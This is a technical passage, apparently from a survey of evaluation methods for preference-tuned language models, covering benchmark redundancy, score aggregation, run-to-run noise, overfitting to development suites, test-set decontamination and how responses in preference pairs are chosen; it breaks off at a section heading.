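A benchmark adds little if it ranks models in nearly the same order as one already in the suite. Developers can check for this by scoring a set of models on every benchmark and calculating the rank correlation between each pair of benchmarks. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) did this for 4,576 models on the six tests of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard v2, all of which are among the fourteen above. The correlation was 0.96 between BBH and MMLU-Pro, but only 0.32 between IFEval and MuSR.

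They summarise the whole matrix in one number, the effective dimensionality. A principal component analysis splits the variation in scores into independent components, and $\lambda_i$ is the share of the variation that component $i$ explains:

$$ED = \frac{1}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The result is 1 if one component explains all the variance and 6 if six components explain equal shares. For two benchmarks on the same scale with correlation $r$, the formula reduces to $2/(1+r^2)$, so a correlation of 0.96 gives 1.04 and one of 0.32 gives 1.81. For the six leaderboard tests, the result is about 1.7. Sha and Zhao treat this figure as a rough screen for redundancy, not as a count of separate abilities.

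Another check is to remove one benchmark at a time. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval changed it by 0.30, the most of any benchmark. In a related method, *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) predicts each benchmark's scores from the other eleven in its suite and tests the predictions on models left out of the fit. A benchmark that the others predict well is a candidate for removal.

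Tests on different subjects can rank models in much the same way. MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects, including biology and economics, but the average correlation between model rankings on two subjects is 0.95. For maths and physics, it is 0.99. A developer who wants variety will get more from adding a different kind of task than from adding another subject in the same multiple-choice format.

Redundant tests also distort an average, because they count the same ability twice. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, the order of most models barely changed, but the leading model dropped to fourth.

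These correlations depend heavily on which models go into the table. MATH and MuSR correlate at about +0.5 across all 4,576 models, but at −0.64 in a selection of 188 better-known ones. A developer comparing versions of one SFT model needs to know how the benchmarks relate among those versions, and public leaderboards don't show this. Across the five preference-tuned Llama models above, the rank correlation between BBH and MMLU-Pro is 0.6. Five models are too few to trust that number, but ORPO scores higher than UltraFeedback on one of the two tests and lower on the other.

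A near-duplicate benchmark is sometimes worth keeping. HumanEval+ applies stricter tests to the same 164 problems as HumanEval. ORPO raised Llama's HumanEval score by 6.7 points but lowered its HumanEval+ score by 1.7, which suggests that much of the new code passed only the easier checks.

### Rankings after equal fine-tuning

Benchmarks for the same skill often rank models differently. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) compared how 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, ranked 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters. It measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.52, so two benchmarks typically agreed on the order of about three in four model pairs. Agreement between the two maths tests was only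 slightly higher, at 0.55.

One likely cause is that some models have seen more training material resembling a particular test. To even this out, the researchers fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's training questions before testing it on that benchmark. They made five passes at each of three learning rates and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

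Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The average $\tau$ reached 0.76, which means that two benchmarks ranked about 88% of model pairs in the same order on average. For the two maths tests, $\tau$ rose to 0.84. The largest principal component explained 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and it correlated with the compute used to pretrain each model.

A score obtained this way measures a model's potential, meaning how well it could perform after further training for the task. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend this method for choosing a model to adapt, and direct testing for judging whether a model is ready to use.

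Direct scores are the relevant ones for choosing preference data, because fine-tuning on GSM8K's training problems could erase the difference in maths that two preference datasets had produced. Such fine-tuning is better suited to choosing a base model, which happens earlier. It also needs training questions, which many newer benchmarks lack.

The higher agreement is partly due to the range of model sizes in the study, from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. When all the models are prepared equally, the larger ones may outperform the smaller ones on almost every benchmark. The result is therefore little evidence of whether benchmarks would agree on which of two versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model is better.

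Because agreement between tests is low before fine-tuning, a single maths test is weak evidence about maths in general, so important skills need at least two tests, preferably in different formats. Similar-looking tests can disagree because of their scoring programs alone. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), two cybersecurity benchmarks that both test how well models score software vulnerabilities used incompatible rules for extracting and scoring answers. Their rankings of the same ten models had a $\tau$ of only 0.29.

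### Combining the scores

The next table applies several methods to the six Llama models. The mean by skill gives each of the six skill groups equal weight. For the mean rank, the best model on each benchmark gets 1 and the worst gets 6, and tied models each get the average of their places. The last column shows the biggest drop below the SFT model on any skill.

| Preference data | Mean of 14 tests | Mean by skill | Mean rank | Largest loss on a skill |
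|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 58.3 | 1.9 | None |
| ORPO | 52.09 | 55.6 | 3.0 | 1.23 (commonsense) |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 55.0 | 3.4 | 0.86 (instruction following) |
| HelpSteer | 50.44 | 54.3 | 4.1 | 0.69 (reasoning) |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 53.7 | 4.4 | 6.75 (commonsense) |
| None (SFT only) | 50.09 | 53.8 | 4.1 | – |

TuluDPO ranks first on all three averages, and it stays first if any one benchmark is left out. The lower rankings are less stable. Code-Preference-Pairs scores slightly higher than the SFT model on the plain mean but slightly lower on the other two averages.

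The usual method is a **plain mean**, but its weights are easy to overlook. Knowledge has four tests here and instruction following has one, so knowledge counts four times as much. Tests with a wider spread of scores also have more influence. The six models differ by up to 12.9 points on ARC-C but only 1.5 on GPQA, so GPQA can hardly affect the result.

A plain mean is also vulnerable to one extreme score. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calculates how many benchmarks a developer would have to target in training to reach first place. The developer adds up the possible gains, largest first, until they reach the gap to the leader's mean multiplied by the number of benchmarks. Code-Preference-Pairs trails TuluDPO by an average of 3.8 points over 14 benchmarks, or 53 points in total. Raising its MATH score from 15 to about 68 by training on similar problems would close that gap, but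 would only improve its mean rank from 4.4 to 4.1.

**Mean by skill.** Averaging scores within each skill, and then across skills, prevents a skill from gaining weight just because it has more tests. However, the result depends on how the developer groups the tests, and a skill with a single test, such as instruction following here, gets a large weight based on little evidence.

**Normalised scores** put benchmarks on a common scale before averaging. One version sets random guessing to 0 and a perfect score to 100. WinoGrande questions have two options, so guessing earns 50%, a score of 76.4 becomes 52.8, and each one-point gain on the benchmark counts as two. Another version divides each benchmark's scores by their spread across the candidate models. This gives GPQA as much influence as ARC-C, but it magnifies differences of a fraction of a point that may be pure noise.

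Averaging ranks avoids the problem of different scales. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026), for example, uses ranks to combine results on image tasks whose metrics have different units. But ranks don't show the size of each difference. Code-Preference-Pairs leads on GPQA by 0.25 points and on HumanEval by 3.4, yet each lead counts as one place.

Using ranks also makes the comparison between two models depend on which other models are included. HelpSteer and the SFT model tie in the table. Removing UltraFeedback would put the SFT model ahead, and removing ORPO would put HelpSteer ahead, even though the scores of the two tied models would not change.

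**A minimum for each skill.** A developer can reject any dataset that lowers a skill by more than a set amount, then choose the remaining dataset with the best average. With a limit of two points, only Code-Preference-Pairs fails. With a limit of one point, ORPO also fails, and UltraFeedback takes second place. This is the only one of the five methods that prevents a large gain in code from offsetting a large loss in commonsense. The limit must be larger than the noise in the scores, or it will reject good datasets at random.

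No set of weights can rescue an average when two benchmarks pull in opposite directions. Suppose that two benchmarks, each scaled to the same spread, have a correlation of $\rho$. Sha and Zhao prove that the best compromise is to weight them equally, and that the correlation of this average with either benchmark is

$$\frac{1+\rho}{\sqrt{2+2\rho}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

For BBH and MMLU-Pro, with $\rho = 0.96$, this gives 0.99, so the average represents both well. For MATH and MuSR in the 188-model selection, with $\rho = -0.64$, it gives 0.42, so the average represents both poorly. A developer then has to decide which ability matters more.

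It is easy to test whether a ranking depends on the weights. Sha and Zhao tried 10,000 random sets of weights on the leaderboard's six tests, and a different model took first place 38% of the time. The leader under equal weights was only 441st on MATH. The ranking in *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, is more stable. Dropping any one of its nine metrics left the ranking almost unchanged ($\tau \geq 0.974$), and the top three stayed the same. If modest reweighting changes the winner, the scores for each skill are more informative than the average.

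### The costs of a broad suite

Adding a benchmark means running it on every candidate model. Djuhera and colleagues needed 40 DPO runs and 672 benchmark scores to compare five datasets and the SFT baseline across eight models. Shibaev and colleagues say that smaller research groups often report a single benchmark because of computing costs, page limits and the work of setting up each test's software. They consider one benchmark adequate for quick checks during development, but not for broad claims about ability.

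Removing redundant questions can be a better way to save money than removing whole benchmarks. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) notes that many benchmarks contain questions that are similarly worded or that produce nearly the same ranking of models. Running both questions in such a pair costs about twice as much as running one and adds little information.

Some benchmarks stop being useful once most candidates answer nearly every question correctly, because the remaining differences are small and come from a few items. Sha and Zhao found signs of this in SWE-bench Verified, whose effective dimensionality fell by 28% as the average success rate rose from 25% to 66%. The decline disappeared when they looked only at the 70 tasks whose scores still varied about as much as before. This suggests that maintainers can restore some of a benchmark's value by replacing the tasks that nearly every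 system solves.

A test can also be too hard to separate datasets. The smallest SmolLM2 model that Djuhera and colleagues tested scored between 1.2% and 2.4% on HumanEval with every dataset, or two to four problems out of 164. HumanEval is therefore nearly useless for choosing preference data for that model, though it separates the datasets well for Llama 3.1 8B. Because a test's difficulty depends on the models being compared, a developer should check the spread of their scores before relying on the test.

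Replacing a benchmark breaks the comparison with older results, so it helps to run the old and new versions together for a while. Researchers are slow to switch. Shibaev and colleagues point out that SWE-bench was still the most popular benchmark of its kind when they wrote in 2026, although researchers had raised concerns about leaked answers and weak tests in 2024.

A long list of tests also gives less weight to the ones that matter most to the developer. Llama's 10-point gain on the two code tests added 1.4 points to the mean of 14 benchmarks. In a suite of 40, it would add only 0.5, and a slight drop on other tests could hide it. If the model is mainly for code, the developer should give code more weight or set a minimum score for it. They should decide this before seeing any results, because afterwards it is too easy to choose weights that favour a dataset someone already prefers.

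## Protecting the measurement from noise, overfitting and contamination

A preference dataset can rank first in a comparison without being the best one. The model trained on it may have scored well by chance, the developer may have tuned the recipe to the tests, or the training data may contain the test questions. Repeating the evaluation helps only with the first problem, so overfitting and contamination need separate checks.

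### Variation between runs of the same test

A language model usually picks each token at random from the probabilities it has computed, so its benchmark score varies a little between runs. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) measured this variation by running 14 models, some from other developers, three times on each benchmark. For each benchmark, they calculated the standard deviation of each model's three scores, then averaged these standard deviations across the models.

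The standard deviation $\sigma$ of one score gives the difference that two models must show before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The errors of two independent runs add up, so the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. If the errors are normally distributed, 95% of differences between two equally good models lie within 1.96 of these standard deviations. Averaging $m$ runs of each model divides the result by $\sqrt{m}$:

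$$d_{\min} = \frac{1.96\,\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}$$

For IFEval, with $\sigma = 0.88$, this gives 2.4 points with one run of each model and 1.4 points with three.

| Benchmark | Standard deviation | Difference needed, one run each | Difference needed, three runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 1.48 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| AlpacaEval | 1.24 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| IFEval | 0.88 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.54 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
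| HumanEval+ | 0.46 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| BBH | 0.39 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| MATH | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| MMLU | 0.22 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

For example, the last column applies to Olmo 3 Think, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, because the model's published scores are means of three runs. DPO raised its GPQA score from 45.8 to 48.6 and lowered its IFEval score from 77.9 to 75.9. Both changes exceed the threshold, but the drop on BBH from 84.1 to 83.7 does not.

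These thresholds are slightly too low because a standard deviation estimated from only three scores is, on average, about 11% too low. Correcting for that would raise the single-run threshold for IFEval from 2.4 to about 2.8. Using many benchmarks also makes a false alarm more likely. If two models are equally good, the chance that at least one of 14 independent tests shows a difference above its 95% threshold is 51%.

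Averages across benchmarks are much steadier than individual scores. If the errors on the 14 benchmarks that Ettinger and colleagues measured are independent, the plain mean has a standard deviation of 0.18, and two models need to differ by only 0.5 points for the gap to stand out from the noise. GPQA, AlpacaEval and IFEval contribute 72% of the mean's variance. Running these three tests three times and the other eleven once lowers the threshold to 0.36 points. Running all 14 three times lowers it to 0.29 but takes much more computing, and evaluation already took 10 to 20% of the computing budget while the team was developing its 7-billion-parameter recipe.

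### Several answers per question, and a limited set of questions

Some tests look stable only because the developer sampled many answers per question and averaged them. Ettinger and colleagues used 32 answers per problem on AIME, a mathematics competition, and ten on the coding tests. Averaging $k$ answers divides the run-to-run standard deviation by $\sqrt{k}$. With one answer per problem, the standard deviation on AIME 2024 would have been about 3.1 points instead of 0.54, and two models would have needed to differ by more than 8 points for the difference to be distinguishable from noise.

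However many answers a developer samples, AIME 2024 still has only 30 problems. Another 30 of the same kind would give a different score. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model answers question $i$ correctly, and $n$ is the number of questions, the variance of the score is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(p_i)}{n} + \frac{\text{mean}\left[p_i(1-p_i)\right]}{nk}$$

The first term comes from the choice of questions and shrinks only as the number of questions grows. The second comes from sampling the answers and also shrinks as $k$ grows. The Olmo 3 measurements cover only the second term, because every run used the same questions.

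With one answer per question, the two terms add up to $\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})/n$, where $\bar{p}$ is the average score. This gives a standard error of 1.7 points for a model that passes 80% of IFEval's roughly 540 prompts, about twice the run-to-run figure, and 3.8 points for a model that solves 60% of HumanEval's 164 problems. A developer needs to account only for run-to-run noise to claim that one model beats another on these particular prompts, but for both terms to claim that it follows instructions better in general.

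A paired comparison removes much of the error that comes from the questions. Suppose model A passes 432 of 540 prompts (80.0%) and model B passes 443 (82.0%). Treated as two separate samples, the scores differ by 2.0 points with a standard error of 2.4. But both models took the same prompts, and they will usually both pass the easy ones and both fail the hardest. Only the prompts on which they differ say anything about which is better. If B alone passes $b = 35$ prompts and A alone passes $c = 24$, the standard error of the difference is

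$$\frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{59 - 0.22}}{540} \approx 1.4 \text{ points}$$

The 95% interval for B's lead then runs from −0.7 to 4.8 points, which still includes zero. At the noise level that Ettinger and colleagues measured, two runs of the same model would disagree on about 46 of the prompts, so 59 disagreements are weak evidence of any difference. This calculation requires the result for every question. The evaluation software that Lambert and colleagues released with Tülu 3 saves these results alongside the totals.

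### Variation between training runs

Training twice on the same data with different random seeds produces two different models, and retesting one of them cannot reveal this variation. Lambert and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter SFT model with five seeds, and its average score stayed between 59.8 and 60.1. With three seeds, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6.

If preference tuning varied as much between runs as that larger model did, a two-point difference between two data mixtures, each trained once, would be very weak evidence that one is better. These runs were all SFT, though, and DPO may vary more or less. A developer can estimate the variation by training the leading mixture two or three times before trusting its lead.

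Lambert and colleagues kept the best seed at each size. The score of 72.6 fairly describes that one model on those tests, but anyone who repeats the recipe should expect a score closer to 71.5, the average of the three runs.

### Why the winning score is too high

Luck inflates the best of several scores by an amount that depends on the number of candidates. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, compared nine mixtures of preference data. Suppose nine such mixtures were equally good, and each score had an independent normal error with standard deviation $\sigma$.

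The probability that one score lies less than $z$ standard deviations above the true value is $\Phi(z)$, the cumulative normal distribution. The probability that all nine do is $\Phi(z)^9$. This equals one half when $\Phi(z) = 0.5^{1/9} \approx 0.926$, which means $z \approx 1.45$. Half the time, then, the best score is at least 1.45 standard deviations too high. Its average excess is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \cdot 9\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^8\,dz \approx 1.49$$

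where $\varphi$ is the normal density. This comes to 1.3 points on IFEval and 2.2 on GPQA, with no real difference between the mixtures. The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 0.56 standard deviations with two to 1.87 with twenty and 2.51 with a hundred.

The thresholds in the table also no longer apply when a candidate has been selected as the best of several. A single candidate no better than the baseline will appear significantly better 2.5% of the time, but the best of nine such candidates will do so about 13% of the time.

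The remedy is to evaluate the top-scoring candidate again and use only the new score. Averaging the old score with one new run would keep half of the bias. The bias is smaller if the candidates differ by much more than the noise. Whether or not they do, the top scorer is still the best choice, and only the estimate of its performance needs replacing.

Rerunning the evaluation corrects only for luck in sampling the answers. The developer has to retrain the winning model with a different seed to find out whether its lead came from luck in the original seed, and test it on different questions to find out whether its training data happened to suit the ones in the suite.

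### Development and unseen suites

A developer who makes dozens of decisions with the same tests will gradually fit the recipe to them, even if the scores are perfectly precise. Lambert and colleagues therefore kept an unseen suite and matched it skill by skill to the development suite, so that they could check whether a gain on one test reflected a wider gain in the skill.

| Skill | Development suite | Unseen suite |
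|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU, PopQA, TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro, GPQA |
| Reasoning | BBH, DROP | AGIEval English |
| Maths | MATH, GSM8K | DeepMind Mathematics |
| Code | HumanEval, HumanEval+ | BigCodeBench |
| Instruction following | IFEval, AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval-OOD, HREF |
| Safety | Average of six tests | None |

They also designed the unseen tests separately, with prompts closer to ordinary use. Half of the development tests show the model several solved examples first, while the unseen ones mostly give plain instructions and state the answer format.

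IFEval-OOD is one of two tests built for this purpose. IFEval has 25 types of constraint, such as a set number of paragraphs. IFEval-OOD has 52 others, such as ending every sentence with an emoji, mostly attached to real user prompts. Human annotators checked that each prompt made sense with its constraint.

The next table shows how DPO changed the scores of the SFT models on one pair of tests for each skill.

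| Development test → unseen test | 8B, development | 8B, unseen | 70B, development | 70B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU → GPQA | +2.8 | −0.7 | +4.4 | +4.7 |
| BBH → AGIEval English | −2.1 | +5.6 | −0.9 | +1.8 |
| MATH → DeepMind Mathematics | +10.5 | +0.7 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
| HumanEval → BigCodeBench | −2.3 | −2.0 | −0.5 | +10.8 |
| IFEval → IFEval-OOD | +8.3 | +6.3 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| Mean | +3.4 | +2.0 | +2.4 | +3.3 |

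The benefit of DPO carried over on average, but not in maths, at either model size. Lambert and colleagues suspect that a formatting habit is the cause. MATH often calls for answers in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and the tuned models kept using it in DeepMind Mathematics, where it wasn't required. This often disrupted their reasoning and also made the scoring program miss answers, so part of the shortfall may come from the scoring rather than the models' maths.

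The code results are less reliable. The version of BigCodeBench used here has 148 problems, so the 8-billion-parameter model's loss of 2.0 points amounts to three problems. That model's score fell from 11.5 after SFT to 9.5 after DPO and 7.4 at the end, so Lambert and colleagues' statement that the later training stages still improved results on the unseen coding test holds only for the larger model.

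### Which data decisions carried over

Lambert and colleagues also removed parts of the SFT data one at a time and compared how far scores fell on both suites. Their maths data passed this check, since removing it lowered the score by 8.0 points on MATH and by 9.0 on DeepMind Mathematics.

The "persona" data did not do as well. GPT-4o wrote these synthetic prompts from the viewpoint of many invented characters, and they cover maths, code and precise instructions. Removing them lowered the IFEval score from 72.8 to 53.6 but made no measurable difference on the unseen test, IFEval-OOD, where the score went from 17.6 to 18.0. A developer who saw only the IFEval scores would conclude that this dataset was indispensable.

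The researchers had generated the instruction-following part of the persona data from the same 25 types of constraint that IFEval tests, so the model learned those types rather than how to obey constraints in general. Searching the training data for copied test questions would not have caught this problem, because it can occur without any.

Lambert and colleagues go further and conclude that models in general overfit to IFEval, because every model they tested scored far lower on IFEval-OOD. Tülu 3 8B, for example, scored 82.4 on IFEval and 24.3 on IFEval-OOD. This gap alone is weak evidence of overfitting, because the new constraints may be harder. One requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. The persona experiment is stronger evidence because it changes the data and keeps both tests the same.

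The only preference-data decision they checked against the unseen suite was how many different prompts to include. The trend carried over on average, again with maths as the exception. They repeated source-mixing experiments on the unseen suite only for SFT data, so it remains open whether their choice of preference sources would also have performed best there.

Developers soon start using the benchmarks in an unseen suite to make development decisions. GPQA and AGIEval were in the unseen suite for Tülu 3, but Ettinger and colleagues, many of them from the institute that developed Tülu 3, later added both to the suite they used to choose among versions of Olmo 3. A team that reuses unseen benchmarks this way needs new tests for its final measurement.

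### IFEval and IFBench in Olmo 3

Olmo 3 offers a newer comparison of two instruction-following tests, and one in which the gains did carry over.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 32B after SFT | 83.9 | 37.0 |
| After DPO | 80.6 | 34.4 |
| After reinforcement learning (3.0) | 89.0 | 47.6 |
| After longer reinforcement learning (3.1) | 93.8 | 68.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 86.5 | 37.3 |
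| Qwen 3 VL 32B Think | 85.5 | 55.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.4 | 31.3 |

IFEval and IFBench scores moved in the same direction at every stage. DPO lowered both slightly, and reinforcement learning raised both. In the last stage IFEval rose by 4.8 points and IFBench by 20.5, whereas overfitting to IFEval would have produced a larger gain on IFEval than on IFBench. At 89.0, the model had little room left to improve on IFEval, so the gain there understated the change.

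IFEval also distinguishes poorly between models. The three models from other developers score within 1.1 points of each other on IFEval, less than the single-run threshold of 2.4, but their IFBench scores range from 31.3 to 55.1. A developer who compared preference datasets on IFEval alone could miss a difference that large.

Agreement between IFEval and IFBench can show that a model has learned more than a list of constraints, but not that users will find it more helpful. Both benchmarks reward responses that pass a program's checks, as did much of the reinforcement learning. During the same final stage, the model's length-controlled AlpacaEval score fell from 74.2 to 69.1.

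### Searching the training data for test questions

Contamination inflates published scores. It can also lead developers to keep a worse model, because they use the same benchmarks to monitor training and select checkpoints, as *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on two of its open models, points out.

The usual defence is to look for shared strings of words. Ettinger and colleagues applied it to the data for SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, using the software and recommended settings from Tülu 3. The procedure compares 8-grams, which are sequences of eight consecutive tokens. Lambert and colleagues describe it as follows:

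1. Take the prompt of each training example, or all the user's turns in a longer conversation. They left out the responses because developers often generate new ones.
2. Mark a token in a test question as matched if it belongs to an 8-gram that also appears in the training prompt.
3. Treat the question as overlapping with that prompt if more than 50% of its tokens match.

An invented question, with words standing in for tokens, shows how changing numbers reduces the overlap: "A baker sells 12 loaves each morning and 30 rolls each afternoon. How many items does she sell in five days?" It has 21 words. If a training prompt changes only the number of loaves, the 17 words after "12" still match in an unbroken run, so the overlap is 81%. If the number of rolls changes too, only the last 12 words match, and the overlap is 57%. Changing "five" as well leaves ten matching words, or 48%, and the method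 misses the prompt. Longer problems have longer stretches between numbers, so the method still catches many problems that differ only in their numbers.

The result also depends on whether the program counts matching 8-grams or matching tokens. Ettinger and colleagues describe their threshold as a share of 8-grams. The question above has fourteen 8-grams, and only five of them (36%) still match after two numbers are changed, so a program that counted 8-grams would miss a copy that token counting catches.

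Word matching also flags uncontaminated text, so Ettinger and colleagues added two exceptions. After inspecting each benchmark by hand, they ignored matches on generic phrases unrelated to the task. Mainly for maths data, they also ignored 8-grams made up mostly of one-character tokens, which are usually mathematical symbols.

The last step is deciding what to remove. Lambert and colleagues called a dataset contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of the questions in any benchmark. They dropped every dataset contaminated with an unseen test. If a dataset was contaminated with a development test, they dropped it when the model did about as well without it, and otherwise removed only the matching examples. Repeated rounds of removal lowered their SFT scores slightly.

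A 2% limit on contamination can still allow a measurable gain in score. A model that scores 70% on MMLU and memorises 2% of the questions gains about 0.6 points, roughly the smallest difference that single runs can detect on that test.

### Known overlaps in public datasets

Many popular datasets failed this check. The table gives the share of each benchmark's questions for which Lambert and colleagues found a match.

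| Training dataset | Benchmark | Questions with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Evol CodeAlpaca | HumanEval | 70.7% |
| DaringAnteater | MATH | 30.7% |
| NuminaMath-TIR | MATH | 18.2% |
| ShareGPT | AlpacaEval | 19.2% |
| ShareGPT | TruthfulQA | 19.1% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | AlpacaEval | 46.5% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | HumanEval | 17.7% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | MMLU | 10.3% |
| WildChat (GPT-4 conversations) | Do-Anything-Now, a safety test | 54.0% |
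| WildGuardMix | Do-Anything-Now | 39.7% |

Lambert and colleagues warn that collections of real chatbot conversations, such as ShareGPT, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, are especially likely to overlap with existing benchmarks. Even a small part of a dataset can overlap with much of a benchmark. WildGuardMix overlapped with well over a third of the questions in one safety test, but Lambert and colleagues removed only 1.1% of the dataset to decontaminate it.

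UltraFeedback matters most for preference tuning because so many preference mixtures include it. Cui and colleagues took some of its prompts directly from TruthfulQA, so anyone who trains on the original version and then reports a TruthfulQA score is testing the model on questions from its training data. Lambert and colleagues used a decontaminated subset instead. Djuhera and colleagues report a gain on TruthfulQA for UltraMix, their filtered combination of five public datasets, and that gain needs checking for the same reason.

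Responses in preference pairs can also leak test data. If a prompt matches a test question and the chosen response contains the right answer, DPO trains the model to favour that answer. A search of prompts alone will miss a test question quoted only in a response. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, searches every turn of its SFT conversations, including the assistant's. Its program takes about 20 evenly spaced eight-word phrases from each test question and drops any conversation that contains at least half of them. *Rufus-Air* acknowledges that such filters cannot rule out all leakage.

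### Paraphrases and translations

A reworded question can share no 8-gram with the original. Comparing embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, can find such cases. Lambert and colleagues tried this but went back to 8-grams, because embeddings did not let them tell a paraphrase from a different question on the same subject.

NVIDIA's newer procedure deals with this by adding a language model as a judge:

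1. A program reduces each training sample to its problem statement and strips out text that recurs throughout the dataset.
2. It compares the statement with every benchmark question, using both shared word sequences and embeddings, and makes a shortlist of possible matches.
3. The judge reads each shortlisted pair. It decides whether the sample is a copy, a paraphrase, a leak of the answer or method, or merely similar in style, and how serious the overlap is.
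4. The program removes every sample that the judge considers severely contaminated.

Only about 3% of the pairs the judge examined were severe. This supports Lambert and colleagues' objection, since a filter based on similarity alone would have discarded much harmless data.

NVIDIA ran this decontamination on its post-training data against 30 benchmarks. It removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the total. Those samples matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6.0% of all the questions, across 22 of the benchmarks. The counts cover data for SFT and reinforcement learning, so they are only a rough guide to contamination in preference pairs.

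To see how much the judge misses, the team made over 10,000 altered versions of questions from two benchmarks and mixed in a similar number of unrelated questions from the same fields. The 13 kinds of alteration included typing errors, paraphrases, translations and more abstract versions. The judge caught 87.5% of the altered questions from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work in a command-line terminal, and 79.1% of those from GPQA Diamond. It wrongly flagged only one unrelated question. So it rarely removes good data, but it would leave about a fifth of the altered GPQA questions in the data. It could miss a larger or smaller share of paraphrases that occur naturally.

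### Contamination in the starting model

Cleaning the preference data does not address test questions that the model saw in pretraining. These may still affect comparisons between preference datasets, even when every candidate starts from the same SFT model, because post-training can change how much the model benefits from having seen them. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) compared models pretrained with and without test questions, then gave both the same further training. SFT and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, both widened the contaminated model's lead. Later pretraining on clean data could hide the lead, but post-training could then bring it back.

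The experiment did not include DPO. If DPO behaves similarly, one preference dataset could beat another because it is better at bringing out memorised answers. Ettinger and colleagues cite a related problem in reinforcement learning, where spurious rewards can raise a model's score as much as correct ones if the model has already seen the evaluation questions. They therefore removed overlap between the reinforcement learning data and the pretraining data for their own experiments on training directly from the base model.

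A developer can test for contamination without access to the pretraining data by adding a benchmark whose questions are newer than the base model. If a preference dataset raises the score on an old maths test but not on a new one of similar difficulty and format, memorised answers are a likely explanation.

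## Choosing the responses in each preference pair

After removing prompts that contain test questions, the developer needs two responses for each remaining prompt. The developer has four choices to make: which models write the responses, whether the model in training is one of them, who or what decides which response is better, and how large the quality gap should be. A response is on-policy if the model in training wrote it and off-policy if another model did.

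These choices are hard to test separately. A better chosen response usually widens the quality gap, and generating the rejected response with a weaker model changes both the gap and the style. Much of the disagreement about preference pairs comes from experiments that varied two of these choices at once. Three of the main studies start from the same model, the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, which makes their results easier to compare.

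### Changing one choice at a time

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tried to isolate the effect of each choice. For each prompt, the researchers took four responses from the SFT model and four from other open models. Llama 3.1 70B scored every response from 0 to 9, and the researchers used the scores to build sets of 30,000 pairs. They ran DPO on each set and averaged the results over several benchmarks.

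| Choice | Best setting | Alternative | Lead of the best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two scores | 2 or 3 | 1 | 1.29 |
| | | 4 or more | 5.42 |
| Score of the chosen response | 8 or 9 | 6 or lower | 9.35 |
| Writers | One on-policy response paired with each off-policy one | Off-policy only | 1.38 |
| | | On-policy only | 2.56 |
| Labelling | Judge scores each response alone | Judge compares two responses | 1.98 |
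| | | Judge compares two, with detailed guidelines and explanations | 3.12 |

The score of the chosen response had the largest effect. In that test, He et al. kept the distribution of score gaps within pairs the same, so higher-scoring chosen responses came with higher-scoring rejected ones. It is harder to explain why wide gaps made results worse. The maximum score is 9, so a gap of 4 or more requires a rejected response that scored 5 or lower. He et al. suggest that such pairs are too easy and lead the model to overfit.

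A specialised reward model produced training data that was 1.4 points worse on average than Llama 3.1 70B's, even though the reward model scored 94.3 on RewardBench and Llama scored 84.0. RewardBench is therefore an unreliable guide to choosing a labeller. A single run of the judge also beat the average of five runs by 1.9 points. Averaging should make scores more reliable, so a difference this large may partly reflect luck in training. If so, the leads of 1.29 and 1.38 in the table are also uncertain, although the main findings held when the researchers repeated key experiments with other prompts and another judge.

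Finally, they combined their best settings in a set of 14,000 pairs. The average score over five benchmarks rose from 40.4 with ordinary preference data to 45.7. Labelling contributed 1.8 points of this gain, the choice of responses 2.5, and the choice of prompts 1.1 (they kept prompts on which different models' responses had similar scores). But the gain averaged 7.6 points on the three LLM-judge benchmarks and only 1.9 on the two collections of tests with known answers, so the recipe is much better supported for chat than for maths or coding.

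In a further test, scores depended heavily on which model wrote the chosen responses and which wrote the rejected ones. In the best mixture, half of the responses were on-policy, and these were sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected. The model trained on it averaged 29.4 on Arena-Hard, WildBench and LiveBench. When the SFT model wrote every chosen response and other models wrote every rejected one, the average fell to 23.4. With those roles reversed, it fell to 15.9, slightly below the 16.9 that the SFT model scored before preference tuning. He et al. suspect that the model learned to recognise which model wrote a response instead of which response was better.

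### The case for better chosen responses

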